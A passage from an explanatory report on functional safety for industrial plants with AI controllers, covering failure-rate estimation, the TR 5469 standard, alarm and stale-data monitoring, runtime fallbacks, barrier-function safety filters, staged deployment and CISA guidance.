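Proof tests also show whether the assumed failure rate was realistic. At two failures per million hours for each device, a plant with 100 devices should find an average of about 1.75 failed ones in each yearly round. If it finds six, the assumed rate is almost certainly too low, since that rate would produce six or more failures in under 1% of rounds.

Operators of small plants learn much less. A plant with 20 devices would have no failures in seven years out of ten. Even after five years in a row without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3.4 per million hours at 95% confidence, which would put each device in SIL 1. Companies therefore pool their experience. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), a Norwegian collection of failure rates from the field, gives separate rates for several kinds of sensors and valves by size, measuring principle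 and the fluid they handle.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six petroleum facilities on land and at sea, and derived higher common-cause fractions than many other data sources give. If the true fraction in the example is 20% instead of 10%, the pair of devices falls from SIL 3 back to SIL 2.

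Six facilities in one industry are a narrow basis for conclusions about other plants, and somebody has to judge from a short maintenance note whether two failures had the same cause. The notifications alone also aren't enough to work out how often a proof test finds a failed device, because that requires a count of the tests that found nothing. Even that count can be too high, because a technician who loosens a stiff valve before the official test will record a pass, although the valve would have failed in an emergency the day before.

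### Software doesn't wear out

The formula assumes that failures are random, so one device may fail today and another in ten years. Software failures are systematic. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, follows IEC 61508 in defining a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, procedures or similar factors.

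Each part of the calculation then becomes unreliable. Two copies of a program that receive the same input make the same mistake, so $\beta$ is 100% and the pair is no better than one copy. Some learned models choose their outputs partly at random, so two copies can differ, but both still lack whatever the training data left out. $\lambda$ is not constant, because a model that misjudges a certain feedstock will fail every day at a plant that uses it but won't fail this way at a plant that doesn't. Repeating last year's proof test finds nothing new, because unchanged software gives the same answers.

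Functional safety engineers mostly control how ordinary software is written rather than estimate its failure rate. They specify what the program must do, review the code and test it against the specification, with stricter demands at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO/IEC note that developers of learned models rely less on a specification and more on data, which leaves reviewers with less to check against. Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist, argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that IEC 61508's techniques can't handle "black box" software whose inner workings nobody can analyse.

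Statistical testing is an alternative. If a model handles 299 randomly chosen emergencies without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 100, the highest failure rate SIL 2 allows. Showing the same for SIL 3, where the limit is one in 1,000, takes about 3,000 emergencies. A simulator could produce that many in a day, but the result holds only if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones. Ladkin calls such methods controversial for safety software. TR 5469 accepts them if the test data resemble real conditions, and suggests including more events that are rare but severe.

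Diversity could lower the common-cause fraction for AI models, as it does for switches. TR 5469, reprinted in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), recommends building redundant models with different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. It is hard to know in advance how much this will help. If two models are each wrong in 1% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of cases. If they share half of their mistakes, both are wrong in about 0.5%, or 50 times as often. Two models trained on records from the same plant will probably share many mistakes.

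Self-diagnostics can also find hidden faults. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that triggers a safe state when an AI component in a car fails, and treats the monitor as diagnostic coverage under the car industry's functional safety standard. Engineers can list the ways a circuit can fail and count how many the diagnostics catch. Nobody has such a list for a learned model, so 90% coverage of known failures is little evidence that the monitor will catch new ones. TR 5469 also warns that classifiers often "fail silently" while reporting high confidence.

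### Standards for AI in safety equipment

TR 5469 was published in January 2024, when mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and some prohibited it. It classifies AI in two ways, one of which is usage level, or how close the AI is to the safety function. The examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | Model that triggers a shutdown |
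| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | Model that looks for faults in shutdown valves |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development | Tool that helps engineers write shutdown logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Controller whose mistakes cause more shutdowns |
| D | Separated so well that it can't affect the safety function | Forecast of energy costs on a separate computer |

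The technology class describes how well engineers can check the AI. Existing standards are enough for Class I, but Class II needs additional methods. TR 5469 states that no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III. The exception is AI at level D, where the ordinary rules apply whatever the class. Deep neural networks usually belong in Class II or III.

A learned controller like the one at Yokkaichi is outside the safety system, but it probably belongs at level C, because TR 5469's example of that level is AI that changes how often the safety system has to act. With the single device above, if a dangerous event happens once in ten years, an accident happens about once in 1,140 years. If a new controller causes one such event a year, accidents become ten times as frequent, even though the safety device works as well as before.

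Levels C and D can be hard to tell apart. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) designed an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels (*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*). The AI advises operators, and a conventional emergency shutdown system acts independently when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. They therefore place the AI at level D. But the AI is meant to help operators avoid a shutdown, which changes how often the shutdown system has to act, so it seems to fit level C. The AI and the shutdown system also use the same sensor readings, so one faulty sensor could make both fail.

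Ladkin raises a more basic objection, that TR 5469 describes AI as a store of knowledge that other software consults for predictions, whereas a learned controller in a feedback loop sends commands to actuators. The wording he quotes differs from the published text, so part of his criticism may concern an earlier version. But the published report acknowledges that its main diagram omits feedback loops, which are where a controller can mask its own faults. A later chapter of the report discusses how to keep a learned controller within safe limits.

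TR 5469 contains only guidance, but its successor, TS 22440, is to contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes the first part of TS 22440 as a supplement to existing functional safety standards. TS 22440 was not finished in 2026. Its third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues described the standard as under development.

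Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work in a message to a mailing list (Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*). He wants AI developers to manage requirements and versions properly and to give solid proof that their concept works, rather than celebrate when a system performs well on some data. He writes that he would currently have to defend a decision to use AI in safety equipment, but he thinks he may one day have to defend not using it, after an accident that AI would have prevented.

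## What makes a silent failure visible or harmless?

A proof test can find a broken switch, but the switch may have broken months earlier. Between tests, companies depend on safeguards that work while the plant is running. Some reveal failures by checking the alarm system itself or by comparing readings with evidence from outside the control loop. Others reduce the harm by limiting what the controller can do or by keeping a simpler way to run the process on standby.

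Each of these defenses misses something. Bulusu points out that a controller designed to tolerate noisy readings may still be vulnerable to manipulated timing, and that a detector that compares sensors may miss an attack that changes how the machine responds.

### Monitoring the monitors

A heartbeat, the regular signal that shows a program is still running, needs a rule for how many missed signals count as a failure. Suppose an alarm program sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the network loses 1% of messages at random. A timer that warns after a single missed signal gives about 86 false warnings a day. If the timer waits for three missed signals in a row, it gives about one false warning every four months and still detects a stopped program within about half a minute.

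But a program can run without doing its job. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), a presentation by the grid coordinator, describes a damaged link between control centres that carried traffic in only one direction. The servers appeared healthy but were not transmitting data. In another case, a failed connection left two servers both acting as the main one, with databases that no longer matched. This can happen when servers monitor each other by heartbeat signals, because a missing signal may mean the other server has failed or only the link has. PJM recommends using more than two servers, so that a majority can determine which one is in charge.

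According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a technical account of the Ohio failure, FirstEnergy's alarm failure would have stayed hidden for at least 40 minutes, until the second server failed at 14:54, even with good communication and a full test after the restart. Sending an artificial event through the whole system every five minutes would have exposed the failure by about 14:19, 46 minutes before the first of the three main lines failed.

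An end-to-end alarm test covers only the path from where the artificial event enters to where the alarm is confirmed. If the event enters as a false measurement, the test does not check the gauge. A test that ends when the alarm appears on a screen would have passed at the Spencer water plant, where nobody was present to see it. Frequent test alarms would also annoy operators, so software should confirm the routine ones and alert people only when a test alarm fails to arrive.

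Time stamps can reveal old data only if the clock is correct. Dajewski (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a control centre that replaced a failed GPS clock with one that was 1,024 weeks behind. When staff forced the servers to use the new clock, they lost the connections they used to monitor and control the grid. GPS satellites traditionally broadcast a week number that returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or almost 20 years. An error of exactly that length leaves the time of day and the day of the week correct, so Dajewski recommends checking the date as well as the time.

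That failure was obvious, but a slow clock could also silently disable a time-stamp check. Suppose software flags a reading whose time stamp is more than a minute behind the software's own clock. If that clock is 20 years slow, every reading appears to come from the future, and the software never flags one, however old it is. The check has to reject future time stamps too.

A stuck gauge can also send the same value with a new time stamp every second. *Stale Data Detection*, documentation for a control-room program, describes a check on the value instead. Engineers set the minimum amount each signal should change within a certain number of seconds. A chlorine analyser with the noise assumed earlier, 0.05 mg/L, would almost never stay within 0.01 mg/L for ten minutes, so a flat line would be good evidence of a fault. But a level gauge on a tank that nobody is filling can stay flat for days,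 so the check would need to account for flow.

NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* requires North American grid companies to have a monitor for their alarm programs, but sets few requirements for how well the monitor works. It accepts operator logs, computer printouts or system specifications as evidence of compliance. A specification can show how a monitor was designed without showing that it would detect a stalled alarm program.

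Trouble with energy management systems is common. NERC has analysed 521 events that companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month. The count doesn't show how many of these events operators failed to notice.

### Evidence from outside the loop

A second gauge might reveal that the first is wrong, which even an alarm system working perfectly can't do. But a second gauge of the same type can have the same weakness. At Texas City, an identical transmitter would have shown the same false drop in level as the liquid became less dense. A radar gauge measures the distance down to the liquid's surface, so density hardly affects it. Foam can cause false readings, but foam and density are unlikely to produce the same error at the same time.

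The flow balance that would have exposed the filling tower also works for heat. Suppose the material fed into a reactor should release 400 kilowatts (kW) as it reacts. Cooling water flows through at 10 kilograms a second and leaves 8°C warmer than it arrived. Since it takes 4.18 kilojoules to heat a kilogram of water by 1°C, the water removes

$$10 \times 4.18 \times 8 \approx 334 \text{ kW}$$

If the reactor holds 5 tonnes of liquid that needs 2.5 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree, the missing 66 kW should heat it by about 19°C an hour. If the thermometer shows a steady temperature, either it is wrong or some of the feed isn't reacting. Unreacted feed is dangerous because it can build up and then react all at once. The heat balance doesn't show which explanation is right, and its accuracy depends on its instruments. An error of 1°C in the water's measured temperature rise changes the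 result by 42 kW.

Engineers can also disturb the process slightly and see whether the reading responds. In the chlorine example, a healthy pump runs at 50% and holds the water at 1.0 mg/L. Staff could freeze the controller's command, raise the pump by 5 percentage points, and wait. Without the freeze, the controller would cancel the change they are looking for.

| Condition | Rise in the reading after the test | Chlorine use before the test |
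|---|---|---|
| Everything healthy | 0.10 mg/L | Normal |
| Signal frozen at the setpoint | None | Normal |
| Analyser reads 30% low | 0.07 mg/L | 43% above normal |
| Analyser reads 0.3 mg/L low at every level | 0.10 mg/L | 30% above normal |
| Pump has lost 30% of its capacity | 0.07 mg/L | Normal |

The test signal alone misses the constant offset and can't distinguish a weak pump from an analyser with reduced sensitivity. Chlorine use alone misses the frozen signal. Together they distinguish all five rows, but not every possible cause. If impurities in the water consumed 0.3 mg/L of chlorine, the analyser would be right but the results would match those of the constant offset, and only a laboratory sample would distinguish the two cases.

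When the analyser reads 30% low, the water already contains 1.43 mg/L, and the test would raise this further, to 1.53 mg/L. Staff may also need to average many readings, because the difference between a rise of 0.07 mg/L and one of 0.10 mg/L is smaller than the noise in a single reading.

### Switching to a fallback controller

Independent evidence helps only if someone acts on it in time, and runtime assurance automates that action. A runtime monitor tracks the system's state and the main controller's actions, and switches to a simpler fallback controller before the system leaves a region that engineers have judged safe. This is useful for learned controllers because engineers have to show that the monitor switches early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe from there, instead of proving that thousands of fitted parameters are right.

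Suppose a tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and a maximum safe level of 10 metres. Customers draw 50 cubic metres an hour, and the inlet can deliver up to 250, so the level can rise by at most 2 metres an hour. The fallback closes the inlet valve, which takes six minutes. If the monitor checks the level every three minutes, in the worst case the level could rise at full speed for nine minutes, which adds 0.3 metres. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at 9.7 metres or lower.

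The choice of fallback matters as much as the switching point. If a learned controller is overdosing chlorine because the analyser reads low, a conventional controller that uses the same analyser will overdose it too. A better fallback ignores the analyser and sets the pump in proportion to the water flow. It would control the concentration less precisely when the analyser is working, but would bring the water in this example back to 1.0 mg/L.

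A conventional controller on standby also has to be ready to take over. If it keeps computing while another controller runs the pump, even a small error builds up in its integral term. With the gain used earlier, an average error of 0.01 mg/L for a week would raise the command by about 500 percentage points. Engineers avoid this by making the standby controller track the command in use, so that it starts from that command when it takes over.

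### Changing an action as little as possible

A switch is abrupt, and it throws away everything the main controller does well. A safety filter instead examines each proposed action and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the safety constraints. Or gives the condition that many such filters use. A barrier function $b$ measures how far the system is from the limit, and is zero or positive as long as the system is safe. The filter allows only actions for which

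$$\dot b + \alpha b \ge 0$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that engineers choose. For the tank, the barrier is the remaining room, $b = 10 - x$, where $x$ is the level in metres. The condition then becomes

$$\dot x \le \alpha\,(10 - x)$$

So the level may rise quickly when the tank has plenty of room, more slowly as it fills, and not at all at 10 metres. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per hour, the highest permitted inflow in cubic metres an hour is

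$$q_{\max} = 50 + 100 \times 0.5\,(10 - x)$$

At a level of 8 metres, the limit is 150, so the filter leaves a controller output of 140 unchanged. At 9 metres, the limit is 100, so the filter reduces the same output to 100. Even if the controller always outputs the maximum, the level approaches 10 metres without passing it.

### When the filter has the wrong level

The proof assumes that $x$ is the true level. Suppose the gauge reads 1 metre low. When the tank reaches its safe limit of 10 metres, the gauge shows 9, and the filter still permits an inflow of 100 cubic metres an hour, twice the outflow. The level keeps rising towards 11 metres. A runtime monitor set to 9.7 metres would switch at a true level of 10.7. The controller, the filter and the monitor all work as designed, but they all use the same wrong reading. Satisfying a barrier condition doesn't by itself show that the estimate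 of the state is valid.

Errors in other inputs can have the same effect on the filter. If customers draw only 30 cubic metres an hour but the filter's calculation uses 50, the level can settle at 10.4 metres even with a perfect gauge.

One repair is to require that an action be safe for every state the system might plausibly be in, not just for the estimated one. If the gauge can be wrong by up to $e$ metres, the condition becomes

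$$\dot x \le \alpha\,(10 - e - \hat x)$$

where $\hat x$ is the displayed level. The true level is at most $\hat x + e$, so any action that passes this test would also have passed the original one with the true level. The table shows what a margin of half a metre does to the permitted inflow.

| Displayed level | Without a margin | With a margin of 0.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 metres | 150 m³ an hour | 125 m³ an hour |
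| 9.0 metres | 100 m³ an hour | 75 m³ an hour |
| 9.5 metres | 75 m³ an hour | 50 m³ an hour |
| 10.0 metres | 50 m³ an hour | 25 m³ an hour |

Even when the gauge is right, the margin prevents the company from using the top half metre of the tank, which holds 50 cubic metres. With the margin, filling the tank from 8.0 to 9.4 metres as fast as the filter allows takes 5.4 hours instead of 2.4. The margin still isn't enough for a gauge that reads a whole metre low. Protecting against that would mean leaving a tenth of the tank's capacity unused, and a manager under pressure to store more would probably ask whether that was necessary.

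The error of a frozen gauge keeps growing, so a fixed margin can't cover it, but a margin that grows with time can. If the filter assumes that the level may have risen at 2 metres an hour since something other than the gauge last confirmed it, then at a reading of 8 metres it can allow at most an hour of filling. With flow meters accurate to within 10 cubic metres an hour, the uncertainty grows by only 0.1 metres an hour, and the tank can operate normally for much longer. Independent evidence therefore makes safety more certain and, by allowing a smaller margin, restricts operation less.

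### Limits that need no measurement

Some limits apply whatever the sensors show. Suppose the water company caps the chlorine pump at 60% instead of 100%. When the analyser reads 30% low, the controller can raise the true concentration only to 1.2 mg/L, not 1.43. The display then stays at 0.84, below the setpoint. The cap makes the fault less harmful and stops feedback from hiding it. However, the plant can then handle only 20% more water than usual, unless the cap rises with the flow.

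Process engineers prefer to go further and remove the hazard itself. Koelemij sees many protective layers in AI safety but very little that resembles eliminating a hazard or keeping a smaller amount of hazardous material on site. A lye tank that holds one day's supply can cause less harm overnight than one that holds a month's, whatever goes wrong with the pump or its software.

Limiting the size of each action also helps, as it did in RAND's simulated grid, but small steps add up. A controller limited to moving a temperature setpoint by 1°C an hour can still move it by 24°C in a day. Koelemij, thinking mainly of sabotage, warns about changes that each look plausible but together bring a plant closer to danger. A limit on the total distance from an approved setpoint would catch this.

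### Giving a new controller authority in stages

Companies can also limit what a new controller may do until it has a track record. In a shadow trial, the existing controller runs the plant while the new one computes commands that are not carried out. Engineers compare the two sets of commands and investigate any differences.

A shadow trial is cheap and safe, but the old controller keeps the plant in its usual states, so the trial never reaches the states that the new controller's actions would create. A new controller that would slowly drive a tank towards overflow can look sensible at every step of a trial in which the old controller keeps the tank half full. The trial may also miss rare conditions. If a certain combination of weather and feedstock occurs on average once in two years, a six-month trial has a 78% chance of not encountering it.

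The next stage is to let the controller act on one unit, within narrow limits, while staff are present. ENEOS followed roughly this path at Yokkaichi.

Tests on separate equipment can miss flaws that appear only with the real system's data or workload. NERC's *Loss of Energy Management System Functionality due to Server Resource Deadlock* (2022) describes a flaw in antivirus software that made a control centre's servers unresponsive. Tests had not revealed the flaw because the test servers had less data to process than the real ones, or at least a different workload. It had been dormant until certain new malware signatures, the data files that describe known threats, activated it. A company that rolls out new program versions in stages but installs new data everywhere at once could miss such a flaw. The same applies to a learned controller that receives new training data or a different set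 of inputs.

Updating a backup server some days after the main one would keep the backup free of any new fault that appears in those days. For the same reason, a company should keep the previous version of a controller, along with its settings and input conversions. Running the old software with a new temperature range could bring back the wrong-conversion problem described earlier.

### Why switching off may not be safe

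A robot can often stop safely, though an arm holding a heavy part needs brakes that work without power. A grid has no such safe state, because generation has to match demand at every moment.

Even the planned removal of one piece of equipment can start a grid collapse. *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), by WECC, the body that oversees grid reliability in western North America, describes one such case. On 13 November 2025, the utility PacifiCorp took a high-voltage line in Wyoming out of service as planned. Several more lines then failed, and in less than six seconds the grid lost over 1 GW of customer load and 4.5 GW of generation. About 250,000 customers were without power for hours. WECC says factors besides the planned outage contributed. But a program that disconnects equipment whenever it detects something odd could start the same kind of sequence, and nobody would have time to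 reverse it in six seconds.

A running chemical reactor keeps producing heat after the controls stop. In the heat-balance example, the reaction releases 400 kW. If a shutdown also stopped the cooling water, the liquid would warm by about 115°C an hour at first, and the heat would then speed up the reaction. A safer sequence stops the feed but keeps the cooling and the stirrer running until the remaining material has reacted. Nuclear reactors also need cooling after shutdown, because radioactive decay produces heat after the chain reaction stops. At Three Mile Island, the core was damaged after the reactor had shut down.

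Every shutdown leads to a startup, and startups are risky. The tower at Texas City overflowed during one. Engineers therefore have to define the fallback separately for each process, and often for each fault. Holding the last command may be safe for ten minutes in a distillation column but unsafe for any length of time in a reactor.

### Practising without the automation

When stopping a process is dangerous, someone must be able to keep it running by other means. An override is weak evidence that they can if nobody has tried it. At Buncefield, for example, the emergency button was not connected. A useful test is to press the real button under planned conditions and check that the valve moves.

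Staff also need practice. Dajewski recommends training control-room staff to respond when they lose their monitoring system, and PJM recommends keeping operations staff at the backup control centre during routine operation as well as in emergencies. A drill for a plant with a learned controller should also switch off the AI tools that summarise alarms or suggest settings, since a real failure could disable them at the same time.

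A drill is most useful if it measures how long a crew needs to regain control, so that this can be compared with the time a fault would allow. Suppose a crew needs 40 minutes to steady a column by hand, but the fault leaves only 25. Switching to manual control then won't work, and the company needs an automatic fallback or a slower process. Crews will tend to be quicker in announced drills than during an unexpected fault at night.

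The evidence for drills is indirect. The 1996 laboratory experiment described earlier supports regular periods of manual control, but it doesn't show how often a plant crew needs them.

### Guidance from CISA and its partners

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight US and foreign partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The document's firmest position is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The agencies reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information.

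In the guidance, "safety" means physical safety, and the agencies don't rule out AI in control. They list predictive models that run on local controllers for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. They write that language models typically belong in business networks, where they can work on data exported from the plant.

CISA advises companies to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should test it on separate equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. Supplier contracts should let the operator disable AI features, and suppliers should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. The agencies also want companies to record the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or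 another program.

The agencies recommend limiting AI that actively controls equipment without a person in the loop. They also warn that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice, and that relying heavily on AI can erode the manual skills operators need when it fails. These warnings weaken the recommendation, because a person who learns of a problem late and is out of practice is a poor safeguard. To counter this, CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses.

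The guidance is voluntary advice and reports no test results. BP and several cybersecurity companies contributed to it, and much of it concerns attacks. It advises companies to set thresholds at which a process returns to a system without AI but, understandably for advice covering everything from dams to traffic lights, gives no figures. Each company has to choose both the thresholds and the measurements behind them. If a water plant judges its AI by how close the analyser's reading stays to the setpoint, an analyser that reads 30% low will never trigger the return.
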